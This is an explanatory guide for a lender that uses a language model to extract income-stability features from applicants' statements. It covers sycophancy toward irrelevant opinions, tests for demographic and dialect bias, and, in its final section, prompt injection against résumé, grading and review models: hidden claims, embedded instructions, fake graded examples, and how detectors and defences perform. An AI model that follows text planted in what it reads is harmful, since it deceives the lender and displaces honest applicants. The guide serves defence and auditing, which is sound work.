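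Reading the model's explanations cannot replace this test. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models chose between pairs of responses labelled with different sources. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" changed how often the models chose the first response by up to 18 percentage points, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the source. Preiss and Yang found that when a suggested grade raised a grade that had been too low, the written review also tended to mention more strengths and fewer weaknesses, so an underwriter who read only the review would see reasons that fitted the new grade.

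### Reduce the effect

The most reliable remedy is to keep irrelevant opinions out of the input. Ordinary code can remove file names, previous scores, attempt numbers and the names of earlier models before the text reaches the extractor. Opinions inside a document are harder to remove because they often share a sentence with facts. An officer might write "shaky, contract ends in March", and deleting the whole note would remove the contract's end date. The lender can avoid this problem in future files by giving officers one field for facts and another for impressions, and sending only the facts to the extractor.

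The prompt should ask a neutral question and list every permitted value. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when the input was not phrased as a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) experimented with the framing of inputs to develop ways of reducing sycophancy. This work concerns what users write to chatbots, so its benefit for extractors also needs testing. The lender is free to reword its own prompt, but rewriting an applicant's statement as a question would risk changing its meaning.

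Asking the model for dates and supporting quotations instead of a judgment should also reduce the influence of opinions, because "I consider my income secure" contains no dates. The model could still choose a convenient quotation when a statement mentions two jobs, so the lender should run the stance test on the extracted dates too.

Choosing a different model may also help. Task scores in the Pander Score study ranged from +12 to +84 across the 18 models, a much wider spread than most wording changes are likely to produce. The lender could use these scores to shortlist models, then run its own stance test on each with real statements and the final prompt.

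## Test whether features carry protected attributes

Even after a lender removes every opinion and earlier score from a file, the remaining facts can point to the applicant's sex, age or ethnic background. The delivery driver's statement might mention that she sings in a Polish choir, or that she stopped working for a year when her son was born. The lender asked for neither fact, but the extractor processes both along with the rest of the text.

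This may not affect her loan, because a text can reveal an attribute without changing the label, and even a changed label may not move anyone across the cutoff. The lender therefore needs to test each step separately.

| Question | Test | Must the lender know real applicants' attributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model recover the attribute from the text? | Have a model guess it | Not if the lender constructs the documents |
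| Does the attribute change the feature? | Run a paired test that changes only a name or the dialect | No |
| Does the attribute change the decision? | Compare errors and approvals between groups | Yes |

### Recovering an attribute from text

Some employers delete names and nationalities from résumés before anyone assesses them. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much information about ethnic background remains. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version of each résumé had no ethnic cues. The other 30 described activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. These cues were explicit, moderately clear or subtle. Every version listed English as the only language.

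Nine open-weight models then named a background or answered "cannot determine". On average, they identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. Every model scored 100% when the cues were explicit, but scores ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the cues were subtle. The average depends on the researchers' mix of cues, so the rate for real résumés could be quite different.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had earlier found, in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, that the languages listed on anonymised Singaporean résumés were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly. They always removed languages last, so they could not tell whether the other clues would have been enough. Chen and Xiao's results show that other clues can be enough. This makes redaction harder, because software can delete a "languages" field by rule but cannot easily find clues scattered through ordinary sentences.

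A language model can also add signs of a protected attribute to the text it writes. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, paired each with 40 names that varied by gender and by German or Turkish origin, and asked for résumés in German. They then deleted the names, made gendered job titles neutral, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. The classifier distinguished résumés written for male names from those written for female names with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where 0.5 is chance. For distinguishing German from Turkish names, the AUCs were 0.499 and 0.540, respectively.

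One of the most reliable clues was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for "specialist" that the models used more often for women. The profiles did not state the person's sex, so the signal came entirely from how the models responded to the names. An extractor that writes summaries could also reveal sex through its word choice if the applicant's name is in the prompt. A label with three permitted values leaves much less room for this.

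The lender should therefore run the recovery test on the extracted features as well as on the documents. It should give the classifier all the features together, because clues that are weak individually can be strong in combination. In Tan and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash identified gender little better than chance from languages alone. Adding activities raised its F1 score to 0.77, and adding volunteering and hobbies as well raised it to 0.98.

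### Forced choices can exaggerate bias

A model that can recover an attribute does not necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao also had the models score each résumé out of 100 for a specific job, and any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. This is reassuring, but every candidate met all the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted everyone. As with the stance test, the lender should include many applicants near its cutoff in its own test.

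In the third experiment, the models chose between two résumés. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time. When they had to pick one, they mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they tended to favour a résumé with an additional section over one without. In comparisons with Anglo résumés, the selection ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the other's) was 0.39, which means the less-selected group would win about 28 out of 100 direct contests. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

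A forced choice can produce such a ratio from a tiny preference because it records every preference as a full win. Suppose a model would score two résumés 80.1 and 80.0. If it always chooses the higher-scoring one, the other candidate loses every time over a tenth of a point. Running each pair in both orders balances out a preference for whichever résumé is listed first, but not a small, consistent preference for a certain kind of content.

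The 0.39 therefore does not accurately measure how differently the models rate the candidates. An employer with one vacancy and two equal candidates still has to break the tie, and these results are a good reason not to use a language model to do it.

Forced choices do not explain every disparity. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found an average gap of 6.5 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest win rates across 18 models. When the models scored résumés separately, the gap in how often each group received the top score for a job was 6.3 points. Résumés suggesting Chinese men generally ranked highest, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women ranked among the lowest. Counting top scores magnifies small differences, since a candidate who scores one point lower can lose a shared first place. The languages on these résumés also differed between groups, a difference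 Chen and Xiao had ruled out, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

### Changing only the name

The lender can test whether an attribute changes a feature by changing only a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method to test 14 models on 6,006 American job postings. Each posting had four pairs of profiles, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. That answer is a hiring recommendation, but the same method works for any yes-or-no feature.

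Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer provide no evidence about which name does better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs with different answers. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named one does, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a model ignores race, *b* and *c* should be roughly equal, and the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 186, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

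| Model and year | Yes for White name only (*b*) | Yes for Black name only (*c*) | Gap in favour of White names | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | 143 |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points | 104 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | 0.6 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave could explain the reversal. The study included only one model from 2023,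 so it cannot show that the whole generation favoured White names.

GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, but its answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these changes may come from random variation or from other properties of the names, such as how common they are. The lender can measure how often this happens by also comparing two names from the same group.

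The test also needs enough pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs, so a test with 200 pairs would produce about 12 with different answers, split roughly eight to four. McNemar's statistic for that split is 0.75, which is too low to be statistically significant, so the lender would miss the bias. It would need about 1,000 pairs for a good chance of detecting it.

Each feature needs its own test, because names can affect different judgments in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) put names into 211 short biographies and had 19 models answer 39 yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models called people with Black names "hireable" more often than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. But 18 of them called people with Black names "self-disciplined" less often, by 6.0 points.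 An audit of hireability alone would have missed the second gap, which could matter a great deal to a lender that uses a feature such as "financially responsible".

### Changing the dialect

Dialect can have a much larger effect than names. Linguists have long measured attitudes to dialect by having listeners rate recordings of the same message in two varieties of a language. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2024 and found that models linked African American English to more negative traits than Standard American English. Newer models still have this problem.

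Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both varieties, with the same content in each version. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

| Judgment | Change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
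| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 points | Not stated |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |

Part of the first gap might be defensible if "professional tone" refers to the formal English that many workplaces expect, but that argument does not justify the gaps for intelligence or self-discipline. Törnberg used few texts and added the dialect features systematically, so gaps could be smaller for writing that mixes the two varieties. But *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also reports more negative associations with African American English in all ten models tested in a scenario about roommates, and in nine of the ten in a scenario about neighbours. The models came from several parts of the world, so switching to a foreign supplier is unlikely to solve the problem.

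Putting two applicants in one prompt can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. The gaps between dialects were generally larger when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured relative to its spread, grew by about 52%. The lender should process one statement per prompt.

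These studies mostly concern broad judgments of character, and dialect should have less effect on the extraction of a start date. The lender still needs to check, because dialect can also affect which facts the model extracts. In African American English, "I be working at the depot" means the speaker works there regularly. An extractor that treats "be" as a mistake could lose evidence of stable work. Someone fluent in the dialect should therefore write or check the paired statements and confirm that both versions have the same meaning.

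### Finding values that give an attribute away

A correctly extracted feature can also be a proxy for a protected attribute. Suppose the lender extracts the reason for any break in income, and one permitted value is "maternity leave". In a pool of 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the extractor assigns this value to 100 applicants. Of those, 98 are women and two are extraction errors, so an applicant with this value is almost certainly a woman. But the value's correlation with sex is only about 0.10, because so few applicants have it.

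Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes measuring a feature by its most revealing value instead of by an average such as correlation. The test flags a feature if the share of group members among people with any one value reaches

*T* = *Bπ* ÷ (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of all applicants and *B* is the strength of evidence the lender will tolerate. With *B* = 19, a value counts as revealing if it is at least 19 times as common among group members as among everyone else. For women, with *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 95%, so "maternity leave" fails at 98%. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, the threshold is 37%. A fixed 95% threshold would flag a value for this smaller group only if it were over 600 times as common among group members as among everyone else.

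Choosing *B* requires judgment, and Sharma suggests comparing new features with ones the organisation has already reviewed and accepted. The lender should ignore values with very few applicants, since a value that only two people share can look revealing by chance. The test examines one feature at a time and will miss weak clues that together reveal an attribute, so it complements the recovery test on all features. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has applied for related patents.

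### Unequal errors between groups

Decisions can differ between groups because the extractor is less accurate for one of them. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two groups of 5,000, each with 3,000 stable incomes. Specificity is 0.80 in both groups, but sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.75 in group B. The extractor then misreads 100 of every 1,000 applicants with stable incomes in group A and 250 in group B.

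| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable applicants labelled "not stable" | 300 | 750 |
| Applicants approved | 3,100 (62%) | 2,650 (53%) |
| Default rate among those labelled "not stable" | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The lender's overall accuracy of 81.5% gives no hint of this. Three common fairness measures describe it in different ways.

- *Statistical parity* compares the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. The gap here is 9 percentage points.
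- *Equality of opportunity* compares the share who get it among people who should. This is the sensitivity, and the gap is 15 points.
- *Calibration within groups* compares outcomes for people with the same label or score. Refused applicants in group B are safer borrowers than those in group A, by 2.4 points.

The measures can conflict even when the extractor is perfect. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B had stable incomes, perfect labels would satisfy equality of opportunity but violate statistical parity. To equalise approval rates, the lender would have to refuse some applicants with stable incomes or approve some without them. Equality of opportunity is the better measure for judging an extractor because it separates the extractor's mistakes from real differences between the groups. The lender should also compare specificity, since more members of a group get loans they cannot repay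 when the extractor's specificity for that group is low.

With 100 truly stable statements from each group, the margin of error on a 15-point gap is about 10 points, which is enough to show that a gap exists but not its exact size. The comparison also depends on fair reference labels. If the underwriters share the model's bias against a dialect, the comparison cannot reveal it. Törnberg warns that the usual check against a small human-labelled sample is unlikely to reveal such effects. Comparing some of the labels with payslips would help, because payslips do not depend on how an applicant writes.

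### An audit of housing placements

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, measured group differences using data on 471 homeless clients of an outreach organisation. The task was to predict the best housing each person would reach by 2021, from staying on the streets to permanent supportive housing. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the clients' records, with and without a language model's summary of outreach workers' notes.

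For each type of housing, the researchers measured how far the model's sensitivity for each group was from its overall sensitivity.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a conventional model), records only | 61.2% | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Trained Llama, records only | 70.2% | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| Trained Llama, records and summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |

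The summaries reduced the measured disparities with almost no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging because few tests use real case notes, and the result suggests that text can help people whom the structured fields describe poorly. But the test set held only about 70 people, so the difference between 70.2% and 68.6% accuracy is one person. The data had about four men for every woman, so the test set probably included about 14 women, divided among four outcomes. If three of them reached a shelter, one changed prediction would move the sensitivity for that group by 33 percentage points.

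Other results in the audit are also reasons for caution. Without training, both sizes of Llama model had a larger average gap with the summaries than without them. When the researchers told the trained model which field was most predictive, the largest gap with summaries rose from 9.7 to 47.0 points. Lee and colleagues think the instruction upset the balance the model had learned, but a few changed predictions in a small group could produce the same result.

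The notes were also short and heavily redacted, and the researchers say that longer, more narrative notes might give different results. An organisation with a similar system should repeat the audit on more cases before it relies on summaries to reduce disparities.

### Why testing needs data on the attribute

The lender cannot compare error rates between groups unless it knows who belongs to each. Paired tests do not need this information because the tester chooses the name or dialect, but they only show how the extractor responds to those clues. They do not show how often such clues occur in real statements, or whether one group describes its work in ways the extractor handles badly.

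Many lenders do not have data on protected attributes. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in fair-lending work in the United States. Outside mortgages, lenders generally had no self-reported race data, so they commonly estimated race from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. They had no comparable method for most other attributes, such as disability.

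Estimating which group each person belongs to makes real gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group actually belong to the other one, sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.75 appear as 0.87 and 0.78, and a 15-point gap shrinks to 9. The method is also unsuitable for testing whether a feature such as postcode is a proxy for race, because the estimate of race already depends on the address. It is better to ask people their group in a voluntary question and keep the answers in a separate file that only the testers can open.

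Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study had such a separation, but it limited what model builders could learn from fairness tests. Some learned only that their model had failed, without seeing the results that would have helped them fix it. One firm let builders run an automatic bias check but limited the number of runs, because with enough of them builders could have inferred the demographic data.

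Lenders also disagree about how they may use the data. Many of those interviewed believed that using race at any stage of building a model, even to reduce a disparity, could count as discrimination. Others used race to choose among finished models. Black and colleagues reject the stricter view but found that it keeps many firms from using more effective methods.

### Comparing the remedies

The lender should start with redaction because it is the easiest remedy. An extractor can identify a job's start date without the applicant's name, so code can replace the name with "the applicant" before the text reaches the model. This prevents the direct effect of names and the kind of leak that Leininger and colleagues found. It does little to remove other clues, such as dialect or the mention of the Polish choir. Deleting more text could remove relevant facts, and models sometimes rate fuller documents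 more favorably.

Removing a proxy feature from the downstream model works if no other feature carries the same information. Lenders commonly use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove each feature in turn, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. Several of Black and colleagues' interviewees said that this method no longer works for complex models, probably because the remaining features can together replace the missing one. Some firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

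Sharma proposes altering the feature instead of deleting it. In a test on Californian census data, low education revealed membership of one racial category. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. Altered versions revealed much less and avoided between about half and nine-tenths of that loss. However, an applicant might find it hard to dispute an altered value because it is no longer a fact about her. Using a coarser category would be simpler. For example, the lender could replace "maternity leave" with "temporary break with a return date", which keeps the information relevant to income.

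Instructions to be fair are unreliable. In Kondapally and colleagues' study, they often reduced dialect gaps, but not consistently. Further training Llama-3.1-8B to give both dialects the same scores reduced the gaps for some traits and widened them for others. In Tan and colleagues' study, asking for reasons did not help on average, and the gap in top scores rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. In an older experiment with open models from mid-2024, Cook and Kazinnik (2025, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*) reduced racial gaps in simulated loan terms by a third on average by directly adjusting the models' internal calculations. Most commercial suppliers do not give the access to model internals that this method requires.

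Whichever remedy the lender chooses, it still needs to check each group separately, because only that check shows whether the remedy worked. The check can also point to the cause of the errors. If most of the 750 misread applicants in group B have seasonal jobs, the lender can clarify the definition or send seasonal cases to staff, which helps seasonal workers in both groups. A more lenient cutoff for group B would hide the extractor's errors without correcting them, and would make the protected attribute part of the decision.

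### Proxies that also predict the outcome

The hardest cases are features that reveal a protected attribute and also predict default. Income stability could be one, if women in the lender's area are more likely than men to have short contracts. The argument for keeping it is that it measures something relevant to repayment. Without it, this lender would refuse all 10,000 applicants, including every woman with a stable income. Lenders make the same argument for credit scores, which are widely used even though they differ between racial groups.

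A feature may predict default only because it stands in for a protected group. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve defines a proxy along these lines, as a feature whose predictive power comes solely from its link to such a group. A lender can test for this by checking whether the feature still predicts default among men and among women separately. If it does, it carries information beyond the applicant's sex. Sharma objects that this definition depends on which outcome the lender wants to predict, so a feature could count as a proxy in one model but not in another, even though it reveals just as much about the applicant in both.

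Even a feature that predicts outcomes within each group may carry past discrimination, because the outcomes in the training data may reflect it. In the housing audit, the most predictive field was the best housing a person had reached before 2019, and Lee and colleagues suspect it carries forward earlier inequality in access. Some firms in Black and colleagues' study accept a disparity if it matches historical default rates, while others keep looking for a model with a smaller disparity.

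Better measurement can sometimes remove the conflict. If the stability labels were perfect, for example, adding an applicant's district would not improve the lender's model. Before defending a predictive proxy, the lender should check whether a narrower fact, such as the end date of a contract, predicts default equally well and reveals less about protected attributes.

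## Protect the extractor from text written to manipulate it

Even a fact as narrow as a contract's end date can be manipulated, because the lender takes it from a document the applicant supplied, and the applicant gains if the extractor returns a later date. Some applicants will therefore try prompt injection, which means adding text to the document to manipulate the model. Honest self-praise can also sway a score, but prompt injection is an attempt to deceive the system.

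The attack is possible because software joins the lender's instructions and the applicant's statement into a single text for the model. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and the models do not reliably distinguish the lender's sentences from the applicant's. If a sentence in the statement reads like an instruction, the model may follow it.

The added text can be an instruction to return a particular value or apply an easier standard. It can be falsely attributed to someone with authority over the decision, or written to look like examples of documents that earned top marks. It can also contain no instruction, only a false statement that the applicant has a certain job or qualification. Any of this text can be visible or hidden. Software extracts hidden text from the file, but a person looking at the page cannot see it.

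Manipulative text can have a large effect on an unprotected model. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), one added sentence raised essay marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

### How many applicants do this

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for hidden text that seemed intended to influence automated screening (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). They flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in a dataset from July 2024 to November 2025 and 0.91% in one that went back to 2019.

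In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first dataset and 95.7% in the second, the hidden text only added content, most often a list of skills, and gave the model no instructions. Some applicants were hiding text in 2019, before screening with language models was common, presumably to influence keyword searches.

The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that prevalence has risen noticeably over the past one to two years. In the longer dataset, prevalence was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset, the estimated number of manipulated résumés kept growing because the total number of résumés grew.

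The true rate could be higher or lower than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a conservative lower bound. About 14% of the flags were probably false alarms, which would reduce the rate to about 0.9%. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but a sample of that size cannot rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of passed résumés. The rate among loan applicants could be quite different.

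### Why searching for commands fails

Many detectors look for text that resembles an instruction to a model. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text.

| Detector | Manipulated résumés found, of 100 | Other résumés flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

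The first two missed nearly everything, and the third flagged almost every résumé. A hidden list of programming languages contains the same words as an honest one, so a detector that receives only the extracted text has little evidence to tell them apart. The useful evidence is that a reader cannot see the hidden list on the page.

Hidden claims can also defeat the lender's quotation check. Suppose an applicant hides a sentence claiming a permanent job. The extractor could return "stable" and quote the sentence as evidence, and the check would pass because the words occur in the extracted text. The lender should therefore check quotations against the text a reader can see.

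### Two detectors for hidden text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that use the appearance of the page. In the first, code measures how each piece of text would look and picks out any that a reader probably could not see. A language model then classifies each excerpt as an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. The second detector converts the pages to images and gives them, with all the text extracted from the file, to a model that can process both. The model looks for text that does not appear in the images.

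Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés. Both flagged 517 of these, the visual rules alone flagged another 276, and the page comparison alone flagged another 85. The researchers confirmed all 100 flags they sampled from the first group and 60 of the 100 they sampled from the second. They reviewed all 85 in the third and confirmed 41. The precision of the visual rules, the share of their flags that are correct, is therefore (517 + 0.60 × 276) ÷ 793, or 86.1%.

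| Flag a résumé when | Flags | Estimated false alarms | Precision | Share of known cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visual rules flag it | 793 | 110 | 86.1% | 94% |
| The page comparison flags it | 602 | 44 | 92.7% | 77% |
| Both flag it | 517 | Near 0 | About 100% | 71% |
| Either flags it | 878 | 154 | 82% | 100% |

The last column counts only cases that at least one detector found, so if both missed some of the same cases, it overstates how many each would catch. The reviewers also had to infer the applicant's intention from the document, which even careful reviewers can get wrong.

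The visual rules cost about $0.0001 and take 1.35 seconds per résumé, compared with $0.0134 and 25 seconds for the page comparison. For 10,000 applicants, the visual rules would cost about $1 and the page comparison about $134, so most organisations could afford both. The page comparison often timed out on unusually long documents. Both detectors use a language model to make the final judgment, and text in the document could in principle manipulate that model too.

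### The effect on a ranking

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text got anyone a job. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how injected text affects rankings, using synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Two models ranked pools of ten candidates before and after the researchers added a sentence to one résumé. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to prefer them, and it added no qualifications.

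| Model | Added sentence | Places gained when all candidates are equal | Places gained by a weaker candidate in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The mixed pools each had five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. In one of Baxi and colleagues' results, manipulation raised a weaker candidate by an average of 6.5 places. Even if the five weaker candidates had originally filled the bottom five places, their average rank would have been 8, so the manipulator rose to an average rank of 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they say that manipulation occasionally let a weaker candidate outrank a stronger one.

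The gains from manipulation shrank as more candidates did it, and were near zero once about 80% did. Only one candidate can be ranked first, so manipulating gives no advantage when everyone does it.

That protection does not apply to a lender that labels each statement separately, because any number of applicants can be "stable". If everyone manipulated successfully, a fixed rule would approve all 10,000 applicants and predict 500 defaults, but 1,100 would occur. A downstream model retrained on those labels would refuse everyone, as it would without the feature, because the labels would no longer distinguish the 6,000 applicants with stable incomes from the rest.

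### Do newer models resist?

Both models in Baxi and colleagues' experiment are older than those now in use. Newer models generally resist manipulative instructions better, but they vary widely. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 research papers with and without a hidden instruction. Among papers that originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the scores of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash, about 10% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.5% with GPT-5.4. It raised 71% of these papers to at least 8 with Gemini 3 Flash, but fewer than 2% with GPT-5.4.

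A model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of added text on five models that graded students' answers. On average, the attacks raised the grade in 56.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant and largely withstood two of the attacks, but fake examples of graded answers still raised many of its grades.

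*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open-weight models on résumés for 14 kinds of job. Without protection, all but GPT-OSS-120B frequently followed instructions embedded in a résumé.

The newest closed models do much better in tests of agents (models that browse websites or use other software). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan had a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

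These results are encouraging, but most attacks on agents are meant to cause a harmful action, whereas an applicant only needs a slightly better score. More capable models are also not necessarily safer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed over 271,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general capability.

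Even a model that ignores every embedded instruction can accept a hidden claim, because the claim looks like evidence and the extractor is meant to use evidence in the document. Hidden claims made up over 90% of the manipulation that Zhang and colleagues found, so choosing a model that better resists embedded instructions addresses only a small part of the problem.

### The cost to other applicants

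Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants and 500 places on a shortlist, so each applicant has a 5% chance on average. If 100 applicants manipulate their résumés and this raises their chance to 40%, they take 40 places instead of 5 and displace 35 other applicants.

The average chance for the other 9,900 applicants falls only from 5% to about 4.6%, so few would notice anything wrong. But the 35 people who would otherwise have made the list lose their places, and most of them were probably near the cutoff.

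A detector can prevent much of the harm without catching every case. If the employer finds and removes the added text from 80 of the 100 résumés, those 80 people go back to a 5% chance. The group then takes 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.40 = 12 places and displaces 7 people instead of 35.

For the lender, manipulation leads to bad loans. Suppose 100 applicants without stable incomes hide a false claim. With a specificity of 0.80, the extractor would have labelled 20 of them "stable" anyway. If the claim gets all 100 that label, the lender makes 80 more loans at a 20% risk of default, and about 16 more borrowers default. The default rate among applicants labelled "stable" rises only from 6.9% to 7.1%, a change that is hard to spot.

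### Compare the defences

No single defence covers both false claims and embedded instructions, so the lender needs several.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the rendered page | Hidden claims and hidden instructions | Anything visible |
| Separate instructions from the applicant's text | Many embedded instructions, hidden or visible | False claims |
| Restrict the output | Instructions to return anything outside the permitted values | A false label that is a permitted value |
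| Verify claims against other records | False claims that a record contradicts | Claims that no record covers, or forged records |
| Human review near the cutoff | Manipulation that moves someone just past the cutoff | Manipulation that moves someone far past it |

Software can turn each page into an image and read the text from that image, so the extractor receives only what a person would see. This most directly addresses the hidden claims that Zhang and colleagues found. Reading text from images introduces errors, especially in dates and amounts, so the lender should measure accuracy again after making the change.

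**Separating instructions from data.** The software places the applicant's text inside a clearly marked region, and the prompt states that everything there is evidence and never an instruction. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source tool that combines this separation with three filters, which remove hidden content, clean up unusual characters and delete text that looks like a command. On 104 synthetic documents, 16.7% of attacks still worked against the filters alone, and none worked against separation alone.

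The zero was assumed rather than measured, because Barach used a simulated screener whose code never follows instructions inside the marked region. Barach acknowledges this and expects the rate for a real model to be above zero. The tool also cannot yet process PDFs, a common format for résumés.

In Roy and colleagues' tests on real models, the effect of defenses varied by model. For GPT-OSS-120B, a warning that the résumé was not a source of instructions prevented any observed successful attacks. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved greatly when the software also added a marker throughout the résumé text, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed embedded instructions. The paper's introduction says that such measures reduced compliance with these instructions from about 96% to below 6%, which does not match Nemotron's result with markers.

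Warnings also had limited success in Li, Filippov and colleagues' grading experiment, where attacks on most of the models still worked more than 30% of the time. The warnings changed ordinary grades by less than 1%, so there is little reason to leave them out. A separate guard model, which checks each answer before grading, worked better. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, fake examples succeeded 73% of the time with a warning and 15% with the guard. The 15% result holds only if the grader can restore the original grade whenever the guard finds an attack. The guard still missed more than 20% of the answers with fake examples, which differ from the attacks such guards usually learn to detect.

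Separation helps protect against staff as well as applicants. Roy and colleagues had an unauthorised user ask the models to waive a job requirement and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule, 6% when it also limited what users could change, and about 1% when the software also marked the user's text. A lender can go further by giving the extractor no power to grant exceptions. An authorised manager can instead record an exception in the decision system, where ordinary code checks the manager's identity and the extracted feature stays unchanged.

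**Restricting the output.** If the downstream model receives only a label, an instruction to approve the loan cannot directly affect the decision. The manipulator has to change a feature instead. This is still easy if the feature is a broad judgment, because the applicant's text can push the extractor to choose a permitted value such as "stable". Asking for a start date and a supporting quotation makes manipulation harder, because the applicant has to supply a specific claim that someone can check.

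**Verifying claims.** A lender can catch a false claim, hidden or visible, by checking it against a payslip or bank record. Barach treats visible false claims as a problem of truthfulness, which no arrangement of the prompt can solve. Checking every applicant is expensive, so the lender could check those whose approval depends on a single extracted fact and a random sample of the rest.

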